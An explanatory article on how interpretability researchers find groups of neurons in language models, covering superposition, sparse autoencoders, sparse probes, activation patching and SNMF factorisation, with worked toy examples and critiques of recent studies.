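# Interpreting groups of neurons: how they are found, how activation patching tests them, and what would count as understanding

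## Why single neurons are not enough

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network computes its output. Researchers examine the numbers the network calculates between input and output, which ordinary testing leaves out. Much of the work on language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a search for concepts. A concept is a property of the text, or of the next word, that a person can name, such as that the text is French, the subject is plural, or the day is Tuesday. Researchers want to know where in the network the model represents a concept and whether that representation affects the output.

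Sometimes a concept has a neuron of its own. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe neurons in an image classifier that clearly detect curves, but they judge neurons with such clear roles to be rare in large language models. Many researchers therefore look for groups of neurons. They test these groups largely by activation patching, copying an activation from one run of the model into another and measuring how the output changes.

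### Parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network that works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the 12-layer version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and the running total at each token is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

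Attention heads and MLP blocks do the adding. An attention head moves information between tokens: at each position it computes how much weight to give the positions before it, takes a weighted sum of what it reads there, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on one token at a time. It computes a long list of numbers from the residual stream vector $h$, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the list back to the width of the stream. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote the result, leaving out bias terms, as a sum over neurons:

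$$\text{MLP}(h)=\sum_{i} a_i(h)\,v_i$$

Each index $i$ corresponds to one neuron. Its activation $a_i(h)$ is a single number that changes from token to token, while its output vector $v_i$ is the same for every input. A neuron can therefore only add more or less of one fixed vector to the stream. The 12-layer GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each MLP block, or about 37,000 in total.

In the older MLP design, a neuron's activation is $a_i(h)=f(k_i\cdot h)$, where $k_i$ is the neuron's input vector and $f$ is the nonlinear function. Llama 3 and many other recent models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron has two input vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and its activation is the product $\sigma(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h)$ (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*). This product can be strongly negative as well as positive.

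There is little reason to study the residual stream's coordinates one by one. Rotating the whole stream and undoing the rotation in every weight matrix that reads from it would give essentially the same model with entirely different coordinates. This doesn't work inside the MLP block, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues call such a coordinate system a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for its axes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of coordinates that could reproduce a model's handling of subject–verb agreement. They needed about a hundredth as many coordinates when they used the neurons inside the MLP blocks as when they used the blocks' outputs.

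### Neurons that respond to several things

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. In one small language model, a single neuron responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue. A 2020 study of a small language model found that its neurons responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average, according to the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

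The phenomenon is not peculiar to text. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, went looking for neurons that respond to one concept and nothing else in TabPFN, a model for tables of data, using hospital diagnosis codes as the concepts. They scored selectivity from 0 to 1. Most neurons were not selective for any code, and the best reached 0.73. (Their "neurons" are coordinates of the model's embeddings, so the comparison with MLP neurons is loose.)

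Avrahamy and colleagues give some reason to think that a polysemantic neuron responds to several distinct concepts through partly separable routes. Their method, ROTATE, takes a neuron's weight vector and searches for nearby directions that each line up with a small set of vocabulary tokens. They then had a language model describe the concept behind each direction and write sentences that fitted the description and sentences that did not. For 46 to 71 per cent of the descriptions, depending on model and layer, the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others, compared with 17 to 25 per cent for the random baseline. At the lower end of that range, more than half of the descriptions failed this test.

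Conversely, one concept can be spread over many neurons, which is called a distributed representation. Knauer and Rodner connect the two facts by pointing out that a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot have a separate axis for each concept.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Take a layer with just two neurons, A and B, that has to carry three concepts: French text, Tuesday, and plural subject. Give each concept a direction, that is, a fixed pattern of activation over the two neurons. The three directions below have length 1 and stand 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through in their survey of the subject:

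$$d_F=(1,\ 0),\qquad d_T=(-0.5,\ 0.87),\qquad d_P=(-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

When several concepts are present, their patterns add. We can read a concept back by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction (multiplying entry by entry and summing).

| Present in the text | Neuron A | Neuron B | Reading for French | Reading for Tuesday | Reading for plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
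| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tuesday | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Plural | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| French and Tuesday | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A responds to all three concepts and neuron B to two of them, so both are polysemantic. Tuesday needs both neurons, so its representation is distributed. If $s_F$, $s_T$ and $s_P$ are the true strengths of the concepts, the reading for French is

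$$d_F\cdot a = s_F-0.5\,s_T-0.5\,s_P$$

The first term is the signal, and the rest is interference from the other two concepts. When only one concept is present, the interference is harmless if the readout sets negative values to zero, as the common nonlinearity ReLU does. The right concept then reads 1 and the others read 0. When French and Tuesday are both present, each reads half its true strength. When all three concepts are present, they cancel exactly, so no decoder can distinguish that case from a text with none of them.

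This is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a direction proposed as the model's representation of one concept. No arrangement could have avoided the overlap. Shi and colleagues show that for $d$ unit directions in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, are at least $d(d-m)/m$. For three directions in two dimensions, this minimum is 1.5, which the table's arrangement meets exactly, with six pairs at 0.25 each. Real layers have far more dimensions. A space of thousands of dimensions has an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so each overlap can be small.

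Whether sharing dimensions reduces error depends on how rarely concepts occur together. If each of the three turns up independently at one token in a hundred, two or more coincide at about three tokens in ten thousand. Shi and colleagues analyze a smaller case, two concepts in one dimension with patterns +1 and −1, each present with probability $p$. Storing one concept and dropping the other gives an expected squared error of $p$. Storing both and clipping gives $2p^2$, which is smaller whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p=0.01$ the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002. Without the clipping, a linear reading leaves half of each concept's variance unexplained, however rare the concepts are. A linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from activations, can therefore score poorly even when the concept is present.

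Training can produce such arrangements even when nobody specifies them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five artificial features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposed pairs. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

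Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two concepts lie on perpendicular directions halfway between the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both concepts, but a 45-degree rotation separates them perfectly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact. The practical consequence is much the same under either explanation, because researchers looking for concepts still need to look beyond the neuron axes.

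### Directions, and a method for finding them

The example took for granted that a concept is a direction. The linear representation hypothesis makes that assumption explicit. It holds that a layer's activations $x$ on a given input are approximately a weighted sum of fixed feature directions,

$$x\approx\sum_j s_j\,d_j$$

where $s_j$ is the strength of concept $j$ in that input. If so, projecting onto $d_j$ roughly measures the concept, and adding a multiple of $d_j$ pushes the model towards it. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version, in which this is true of all concepts, from a weak one, in which it is true of some. They find good support for the weak version and enough counterexamples, curved representations among them, to rule out calling the strong one a law.

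In a real model nobody hands over the directions. The most common tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on activations recorded from the model under study. An encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from the list:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

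Training minimises, on average over the recorded activations,

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity in the list so that only a few features are active at any token. $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Counting the active features would measure sparsity more directly, but a count has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimize it. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Designers usually hold the columns at length 1, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening the columns to compensate. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which did much to establish the method, extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons, including features for DNA sequences,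 legal language and Hebrew text.

That objective doesn't refer to concepts or to the model's output. People or other models label the features afterwards by looking at the texts on which each one is active. The case against the neuron basis is also weaker than it looked a few years ago. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Using a better method of scoring each unit's influence, they found that explanations based on neurons were as compact as those based on SAE features. Around 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's subject–verb agreement almost perfectly, though that is still a group rather than a single neuron.

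### What counts as a group

The literature uses "group" for three different objects.

The simplest kind of group is a weighted set of neurons, in which each neuron has a number for how much it counts. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 influential neurons. They hand-picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted these into six clusters. When they suppressed the "Texas" cluster, which had two neurons, the model named the capital of another state instead. But altering the "state" cluster left the model's top answer unchanged, although the cluster's label was just as plausible.

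A group can also be a set of learned features, typically sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that seem to share a concept. If the SAE was trained on an MLP layer, each feature is a weighted combination of neurons, and one neuron may contribute to hundreds of features. Interventions on the group then pass through the SAE's reconstruction, which never captures all of the model's activity.

The remaining object is a region of activation space, either a subspace or a manifold. A subspace consists of all mixtures of a few directions. A manifold is a curved shape on which a concept's values are laid out. For example, the seven weekdays might lie around a loop. The individual axes need not mean anything, because rotating them within a plane leaves the plane unchanged.

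None of the three avoids interference. Suppose we delete French from the two-neuron layer by removing everything along $d_F$, which amounts to setting neuron A to zero. This removes French, but it also lowers the Tuesday reading from 1 to 0.75 for a text that mentions Tuesday and contains no French.

### Carried, used, correctly described

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from claiming only that information is present to fully explaining the mechanism. Three questions cover most of what matters for groups of neurons.

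A group of neurons carries a concept if someone who saw only the group's activations could tell whether the concept was present better than someone who did not see them. We can test this using recorded activity. In the small example, the two neurons together easily pass this test for all three concepts, as long as the concepts rarely occur at the same time.

Information can be readable from a layer's activations even if no later layer uses it. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the group's activations and see whether the output changes.

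A description of what a group of neurons does should predict the model's behaviour under inputs and interventions that weren't used to produce the description. This test is needed because a change to the group may affect the output for a reason unrelated to the label, or the label may cover only part of what the group does. Shi and colleagues warn against assuming that meeting one of their levels guarantees the others. For example, replacing the real activations with an SAE's reconstruction can leave the model's behaviour intact without reproducing the model's original computation.

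## Finding groups of neurons in recorded activity

The least intrusive way to look for a group is to run the model on a collection of texts, save the activations, and search them for neurons whose activity correlates with a concept. If the texts are labelled for the concept, the search is a classification problem. Without labels, researchers look for neurons that tend to be active together, then work out what the texts that activate them have in common. Both methods produce a weighted set of neurons.

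### Starting from a labelled concept

A sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most $k$ neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained such probes for more than 100 concepts on the MLP neurons of seven open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Once the $k$ neurons are chosen, logistic regression fits the weights. Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because a layer of 8,192 neurons contains about 92 billion different sets of three.

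The quickest way to choose neurons is to score each one by how much its average activation differs between texts with and without the concept, and keep the top $k$. This can select several neurons that carry the same signal and miss one that helps only in combination with others. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used the score only to make a shortlist. They then trained a probe on many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, retrained, and repeated. For small $k$, they could also run an exact search, which proves that no other set of $k$ neurons from the shortlist does better.

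Their clearest group has three neurons and detects the phrase "social security" in a 1-billion-parameter model. Each neuron responds to the phrase but mostly does not respond to the two words when they occur apart. Each also responds to many unrelated phrases, some more strongly. The sum of the three activations almost perfectly separates "social security" from every other combination of tokens in the data, presumably because few other phrases activate all three neurons at once.

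Several neurons may classify a concept well when a single neuron classifies it badly, even without superposition. For example, a model might have separate neurons for football players, tennis players and hockey players, and a probe for "athlete" would then need all of them. Researchers can check for this, because only one of those neurons would be active for any given athlete. A concept like "living female soccer player" is harder to distinguish from superposition, because neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer" would all be active together, just as in superposition.

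The choice of texts matters as much as the choice of neurons. If the dataset contrasts politicians' names with random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will look specific to politicians. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected scientific paper titles with an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and 1 is perfect). But fewer than half of its activations were on paper titles. Most of the rest were on section titles, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negative examples to lower the score.

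ExpertLens, a method from Apple, selects neurons one at a time. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) recorded each neuron's activation on 400 sentences about a concept and 1,000 about other concepts, then ranked the sentences by activation. The neuron's score is the average precision of this ranking, which is high when the concept's sentences come near the top. Any neuron that scores above a threshold $\tau$ counts as an "expert" for the concept. Their neurons include coordinates of the attention layers, though most experts were in the MLPs. In a pilot on GPT-2, repeating the selection with different random sentences produced sets that overlapped by about 0.8, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set.

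These sets match human judgements of meaning well. Across 1,000 word pairs, the overlap between two words' experts correlated with people's similarity ratings at 0.70 in the smallest Pythia model and 0.79 in the 12-billion-parameter one. Agreement between people was 0.84, and the similarity of single-word embeddings reached 0.25. In the largest model, 42 per cent of the experts shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal". With randomly chosen concepts in place of the four animals, the figure was 0.6 per cent.

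This may partly reflect the sentences themselves, since a text about dogs may well also contain the word "animal". Fedzechkina and colleagues did not test whether activating the shared experts would make the model write about animals. They had found that the outcome depends on how many experts one activates, and they had no principled way to choose the number.

### Readable information that the model doesn't use

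A probe is trained to predict a label from a model's activations, and it will use anything in them that helps. Its training doesn't involve the model's output.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on texts that mention Tuesday and 0 otherwise. A probe using this neuron can identify those texts perfectly. But if later layers are insensitive to the neuron's output vector, we could set the neuron to zero without changing any of the model's predictions. The model might also use the neuron, but for something that accompanies the label. If the meeting schedules in the dataset happen to be exactly the texts that mention Tuesday, a probe using a neuron for schedules will be just as accurate.

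A successful probe shows that, on texts like those in the dataset, the activations contain information about the label. It can also narrow a search from thousands of neurons to a handful.

Deactivating neurons that look alike in recordings can have very different effects. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in models of different sizes that were active almost only on French text. Setting one of these neurons to zero raised the prediction loss on French by 8 per cent on average in the 70-million-parameter model, and by 0.2 per cent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The larger model has about 40 times as many neurons, and other neurons may well carry the same information.

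The problem also affects units trained to be interpretable. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) proposes replacing an MLP block with a large set of small specialised sublayers, but warns that a unit may be active on a recognisable kind of text and still contribute nothing to what the model writes. The paper therefore reports a test in which 100 units were amplified one at a time and two language models rated the resulting texts for a common theme and for fluency.

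### Deactivating clusters, and parts of a neuron's range

*NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) presents a method for finding concept neurons and also tests whole clusters. It takes about 2,000 sentences that express a concept, averages GPT-2 Large's final-layer vectors over all their tokens, and feeds the average back into the model as if it were the embedding of a single word. It then zeroes each MLP neuron in turn and measures how much the probabilities of a list of concept words change. This needs one pass per neuron, whereas earlier methods needed one for each neuron on each example. However, the average comes from the last layer, so it may not represent the same concept when fed into the first.

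The individually ranked neurons had a selective effect in the gender task, which was to predict a masculine or feminine word after a short biography. Deactivating the 11 top-ranked male neurons lowered accuracy on men's biographies from 98 to 5 per cent and raised accuracy on women's from 95 to 99 per cent. Deactivating the corresponding female neurons had the opposite effect.

The clusters did much worse. Kavuri and colleagues ran k-means, which sorts items into $k$ clusters around $k$ average values, using only each neuron's activation when the model received the concept vector. They then deactivated the cluster whose members had the largest average effect on the concept words. Accuracy fell for both genders in all nine configurations, and in the worst it dropped to 17 per cent for men and 10 per cent for women. This isn't very surprising, because clustering on one number groups neurons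 that have similar activations on one unusual input, whatever those neurons do on real text.

In a second experiment, on hate speech, the team deactivated ten neurons, after which the correct last word of ten hateful sentences received an average probability of about five in a million. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give it about twenty in a million. A model that had lost only its representation of hate should still predict ordinary words in those sentences, so general damage seems a more likely explanation for the large effect. The experiment included no harmless sentences for comparison.

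Deactivating a whole neuron removes everything it carries. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose that a concept may occupy only part of a neuron's range. (They study coordinates of a layer's hidden state, so their "neurons" are not MLP neurons.) For each coordinate, they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its activations on texts with a given concept, and assigned the concept the range

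$$[\mu-2.5\,\sigma,\ \mu+2.5\,\sigma]$$

The activations for each concept were close to normally distributed, and their means often differed between concepts. To remove a concept, the researchers set a coordinate to zero only when its activation fell within that concept's range.

In a version of GPT-2 trained to sort encyclopedia articles into 14 categories, zeroing half the coordinates outright lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points on the target category and 15 points on the others. Zeroing the same coordinates only within the target's range lowered accuracy by 78 points on the target and 1.5 on the others. The method was far less precise in Llama 3.2 3B, which had no special training for the task. Accuracy on the target category fell by 99 points either way, while accuracy on the others fell by 66 points with ranges and 91 without. The ranges of different concepts must overlap a good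 deal in this model.

Even the GPT-2 result doesn't quite establish that the concept is located in the range. The rule zeroes a coordinate when its activation on the current text falls inside the target's range, which happens more often for texts in the target category. The rule therefore removes more from those texts, which would produce selective damage even if the coordinates had no special role in the category. Still, Haider and colleagues usefully suggest that each neuron in a group may need a range as well as a weight.

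### Groups without labels: factorising the activations

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) finds groups without being told which concepts to look for. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2026), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied it directly to the activations of MLP neurons. They arrange the recordings in a matrix $A$ with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, then approximate it as a product of two smaller matrices:

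$$A\approx ZY,\qquad Y\ge 0$$

If there are $d$ neurons, $n$ tokens and $k$ features, $Z$ is $d\times k$ and $Y$ is $k\times n$. Each column of $Z$ is a feature, which here means a group of neurons with a weight for each. The entry $Y_{ij}$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present at token $j$. The activations at token $j$ are then approximately a sum of groups:

$$a_j\approx\sum_{i=1}^{k}Y_{ij}\,z_i$$

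The entries of $Y$ cannot be negative, so the method can only explain a token by adding groups together, not by subtracting them. Earlier work on images found that this restriction tends to yield recognisable parts, such as eyes and noses in pictures of faces. The "semi" in the name refers to $Z$, which may contain negative weights because MLP neurons can have negative activations.

$Y$ also records which tokens each group came from, so one can label a group by reading the texts with the largest entries in its row. SNMF fits the strengths of its groups directly for the recorded tokens, whereas a sparse autoencoder trains an encoder to compute the strengths of its features.

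Fitting means minimising the sum of squared errors over all entries, $\lVert A-ZY\rVert_F^2$. Solving for both matrices at once is difficult, but with one of them fixed the problem is much easier, so the algorithm alternates. With $Y$ fixed, the best $Z$ has a least-squares formula, in which a small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable:

$$Z\leftarrow AY^\top(YY^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

With $Z$ fixed, the algorithm multiplies every entry of $Y$ by its own correction factor:

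$$Y\leftarrow Y\odot\sqrt{\frac{[Z^\top A]_+ +[Z^\top Z]_-\,Y}{[Z^\top A]_- +[Z^\top Z]_+\,Y}}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $[X]_+$ keeps the positive entries of a matrix, and $[X]_-$ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones. The numerator minus the denominator is $Z^\top A-Z^\top ZY$, which is positive exactly where increasing the entry would reduce the error. The update therefore increases those entries and decreases the others. It multiplies each entry by a factor that is never negative, so no entry can become negative.

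Between updates, a winner-take-all step makes the groups sparse by keeping the 1 per cent of weights with the largest absolute values in each column of $Z$ and setting the rest to zero. This leaves about 143 neurons in a group in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 14,336 neurons per MLP block. Shafran and colleagues used 5 per cent for the much smaller GPT-2 Small.

The last step turns a group into a direction in the residual stream. The group writes the weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors $v_j$:

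$$f_i=W_V z_i=\sum_j z_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $W_V$ is the matrix whose columns are the output vectors. SNMF features are therefore tied to the model's weights from the start, unlike directions learned from the residual stream alone.

### A factorisation by hand

Take three neurons and three tokens: "Tuesday" in an English text, the French word "chien" (dog), and "mardi", which is French for Tuesday.

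| | Tuesday | chien | mardi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Neuron 2 is polysemantic. With two features, the matrix factorises exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&2\\1&1&2\\0&-2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column of $Z$ is a Tuesday group made of neurons 1 and 2. The second is a French group made of neurons 2 and 3, and "mardi" contains both groups. Without the restriction on $Y$, we could equally well have used the "Tuesday" and "mardi" columns as the two groups and explained "chien" as "mardi" minus "Tuesday". That needs a coefficient of −1, which SNMF forbids.

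To see the algorithm find this, start with a guess for $Y$ that gives "mardi" only half as much French as it should have. Leaving out $\lambda$, the least-squares step gives

$$Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0.5\end{pmatrix}\ \Rightarrow\ Z=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1.22&1.11\\-0.44&-2.22\end{pmatrix}$$

The Tuesday group's weight of −0.44 on neuron 3 is French that has leaked into the group. If the winner-take-all step keeps two weights per column, it sets this weight to zero. The next step updates $Y$. For the French entry in "mardi", the numerator is the dot product of the French group with the real activations, 6.67, and the denominator is its dot product with the current reconstruction, 4.44. The entry rises from 0.5 to $0.5\sqrt{6.67/4.44}\approx0.61$. After the other entries are updated, the next least-squares step shrinks the leak to −0.30, and further rounds keep shrinking it.

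The example depends on varied tokens. If the recordings contained only "mardi", the activity for Tuesday and the activity for French would always rise and fall together, and no factorisation could separate them. SNMF finds patterns of joint activity in a particular dataset, so concepts that always occur together in that dataset will end up in one group.

### Do the groups detect their concepts?

Shafran and colleagues built their main dataset by having GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, write ten sentences for each of 20 concepts. They ran the 200 sentences through Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 2B, and GPT-2 Small, and factorised the activations of several layers, with $k$ between 100 and 400.

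GPT-4o-mini then described each group from the texts with the highest entries in $Y$. For every description, the team generated five new sentences that fitted it and five on an unrelated topic. They measured the cosine similarity between the group and the activations at each token, took the highest value in each sentence, and averaged over sentences. The detection score is

$$S=\log\frac{\bar a_{\text{activating}}}{\bar a_{\text{neutral}}}$$

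so it is positive when the group matches the concept's sentences better. More than 75 per cent of groups had a positive score across the layers and models. Overall, they did about as well as features from large public SAEs, and better than SAEs that the team trained on the same 200 sentences with the same number of features.

However, a positive score is only weak evidence that a group detects a specific concept. The neutral sentences were about something completely different, so a group that responds to any day of the week would also get a positive score for Tuesday. Scores also varied greatly with depth. In Llama, the average was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in layer 31. If the logarithms are natural, those correspond to typical ratios of about 20 to 1, 2.2 to 1 and 1.6 to 1.

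### Do they change what the model writes?

The steering experiment is a stronger test because it intervenes on the model's activity. The team gave Llama and Gemma the opening "I think that" and amplified one feature while the model continued the text. To compare features fairly, they adjusted the strength to reach each of seven target values of the KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities move from the original ones. Because some groups suppress their concept, the team also tried each feature with its sign reversed. They generated eight continuations for each of the 14 settings, or 112 per feature.

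GPT-4o-mini gave every continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. On 50 sampled examples, GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated with human scores at 0.8.

One of the comparison methods was difference-in-means, a simple supervised method that has been hard to beat. It takes labelled sentences and subtracts the average activations:

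$$d=\bar a_{\text{with concept}}-\bar a_{\text{without concept}}$$

The team used 72 sentences of each kind. The method's weakness is that the direction also includes any other concept that is unevenly distributed between the two sets. In the toy example, the Tuesday tokens are "Tuesday" and "mardi", and the only other token is "chien". Subtracting the averages gives $(2,\ 0.5,\ 1)$, which is the Tuesday group $(2,\ 1,\ 0)$ minus half the French group. Steering with it would push the model towards Tuesday and away from French.

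SNMF scored above both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference-in-means, even though it used no labels. The effects were modest in absolute terms. Out of a possible 2, SNMF's average score in Llama was 0.10 in the first layer and peaked at 0.45 in layer 23.

Several features of the design make the comparison less decisive. Each method was judged on its own concepts, and SNMF's came from a small dataset written around 20 clear themes, while the public SAE features were a random sample. Difference-in-means is a better comparison on this point, because Shafran and colleagues trained it on both sets of concepts. The SAEs of matching size were trained on only 200 sentences, and Shafran and colleagues describe that training as unstable. The score reported for each feature is also its best across all strengths and signs.

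The test is also somewhat circular in the later layers. The descriptions for those layers came from the vocabulary tokens that each feature's direction promotes or suppresses most, and the experiment then checked whether amplifying that direction produced text that matched the description. The same circularity affects every method in the comparison, so it doesn't explain SNMF's lead, but it makes the scores weaker evidence that the descriptions are right.

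It is also unclear whether SNMF works at scale. The main experiments used at most 400 features per layer, whereas SAEs often have many thousands.

### A shared core for the days of the week

Shafran and colleagues factorised activations on sentences about units of time and found a group of neurons for each day of the week. The seven groups shared many of their strongest neurons, but few with randomly chosen groups. The groups for Saturday and Sunday overlapped more with each other than with those for the working days.

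They divided the neurons into a core shared by all seven groups and a set exclusive to each day. They then amplified the core and each day's set separately in GPT-2 Large, using the prompt "I think that" each time, and recorded how the scores (logits) of the seven day names changed.

| Neurons amplified | Change for that day's name | Changes for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
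| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared core | n/a | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven |

The core raises every day by a similar amount, and each day's exclusive neurons favour that day over the rest. Of the 42 effects these exclusive neurons have on other days, 40 are negative; the exceptions are that Thursday's neurons slightly raise Wednesday, and Saturday's raise Sunday. In this account, the model would represent Tuesday by combining neurons for days in general with neurons that distinguish Tuesday from the other six, and no single neuron means "Tuesday".

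The published changes cover only the names of days, so the core might instead be a group for dates or for time in general, which would also raise "January" and "tomorrow". Amplifying neurons shows that they can push the output towards a word, but not that GPT-2 relies on them when it predicts "Tuesday" in an ordinary sentence, where their activations are smaller and other neurons are also active.

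To test whether such hierarchies are common, the team factorised activations on 873 sentences about everyday objects and their parts, then factorised the resulting "child" groups again to obtain broader "parent" groups. They amplified parents and children separately and compared the tokens that each promoted. In Llama, 46 per cent of the children's top tokens were also among the parent's top 50, compared with 5 per cent when they paired parents with random groups. In Gemma, the figures were 37 and 0 per cent.

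The comparison with random pairs isn't enough to support Shafran and colleagues' conclusion that the hierarchy belongs to the model and isn't an artefact of SNMF. The second factorisation approximates each child as a sum of parents, so a parent and its children point in similar directions by construction, and similar directions promote similar tokens. Repeating both factorisations on shuffled activations would show how much of the 46 per cent comes from the procedure alone.

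## Groups of learned features and concepts laid out on curves

Treating each SAE feature as one concept is common but unreliable, even when every feature looks clear, because SAE training often produces feature splitting and feature absorption.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a larger SAE has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. For example, a small SAE might have one feature that is active on every weekday name, while a larger SAE trained on the same activations has seven, one for each day. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define splitting by the inputs on which each feature is active. If the broad feature is active on the set $\theta$, the narrow features' sets hardly overlap and together cover it:

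$$\theta\approx\theta_1\cup\theta_2\cup\dots\cup\theta_r$$

Neither SAE is wrong. How finely a concept is divided depends partly on how many features the researcher allowed.

In feature absorption, a feature for a general concept is inactive on some instances of the concept because a more specific feature has taken its place. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues found a feature that was active on most tokens beginning with "s" but inactive on 682 of them. On 306 of those, a feature for the fragment "st" was active instead.

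Absorption makes the feature activations sparser. Suppose a token contains two perpendicular directions of length 1, $p$ for "begins with s" and $c$ for whatever else is distinctive about "st". Separate features for $p$ and $c$ would each have an activation of 1, adding 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single feature along $p+c$ reconstructs the token just as well with an activation of $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41). The SAE in the example was a Top-K SAE, which has no such penalty but keeps only the 40 largest activations. The combined feature uses one of those 40 instead of two.

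Anyone using the "s" feature as a detector would miss those tokens. Ablating the "s" feature would also leave the information in place wherever the "st" feature carries it.

### Features that are active together

One response is to interpret features in groups. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for SAE features that tend to be active on the same tokens in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They scored each pair by its Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. If two features are active on 100 tokens each and share 60, the score is 60/140, or 0.43. If one is active on 100 tokens and the other on 100,000 that include those 100, the score is 0.001, so features that are active on nearly every token are not linked to every other feature.

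They then linked each pair of co-occurring features in a graph and deleted weak links until no connected group had more than 200 features. For some of the remaining clusters, they collected texts that activated the features and plotted the activations using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most.

One cluster in GPT-2 Small has eight features. Seven correspond to the days of the week, and the eighth, the hub, is linked to the others. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Monday" with and without a space in front, and the hub is active alongside the day's own feature when there is no space. This role is apparent only when the features are examined together, because the hub on its own looks like a second Tuesday feature.

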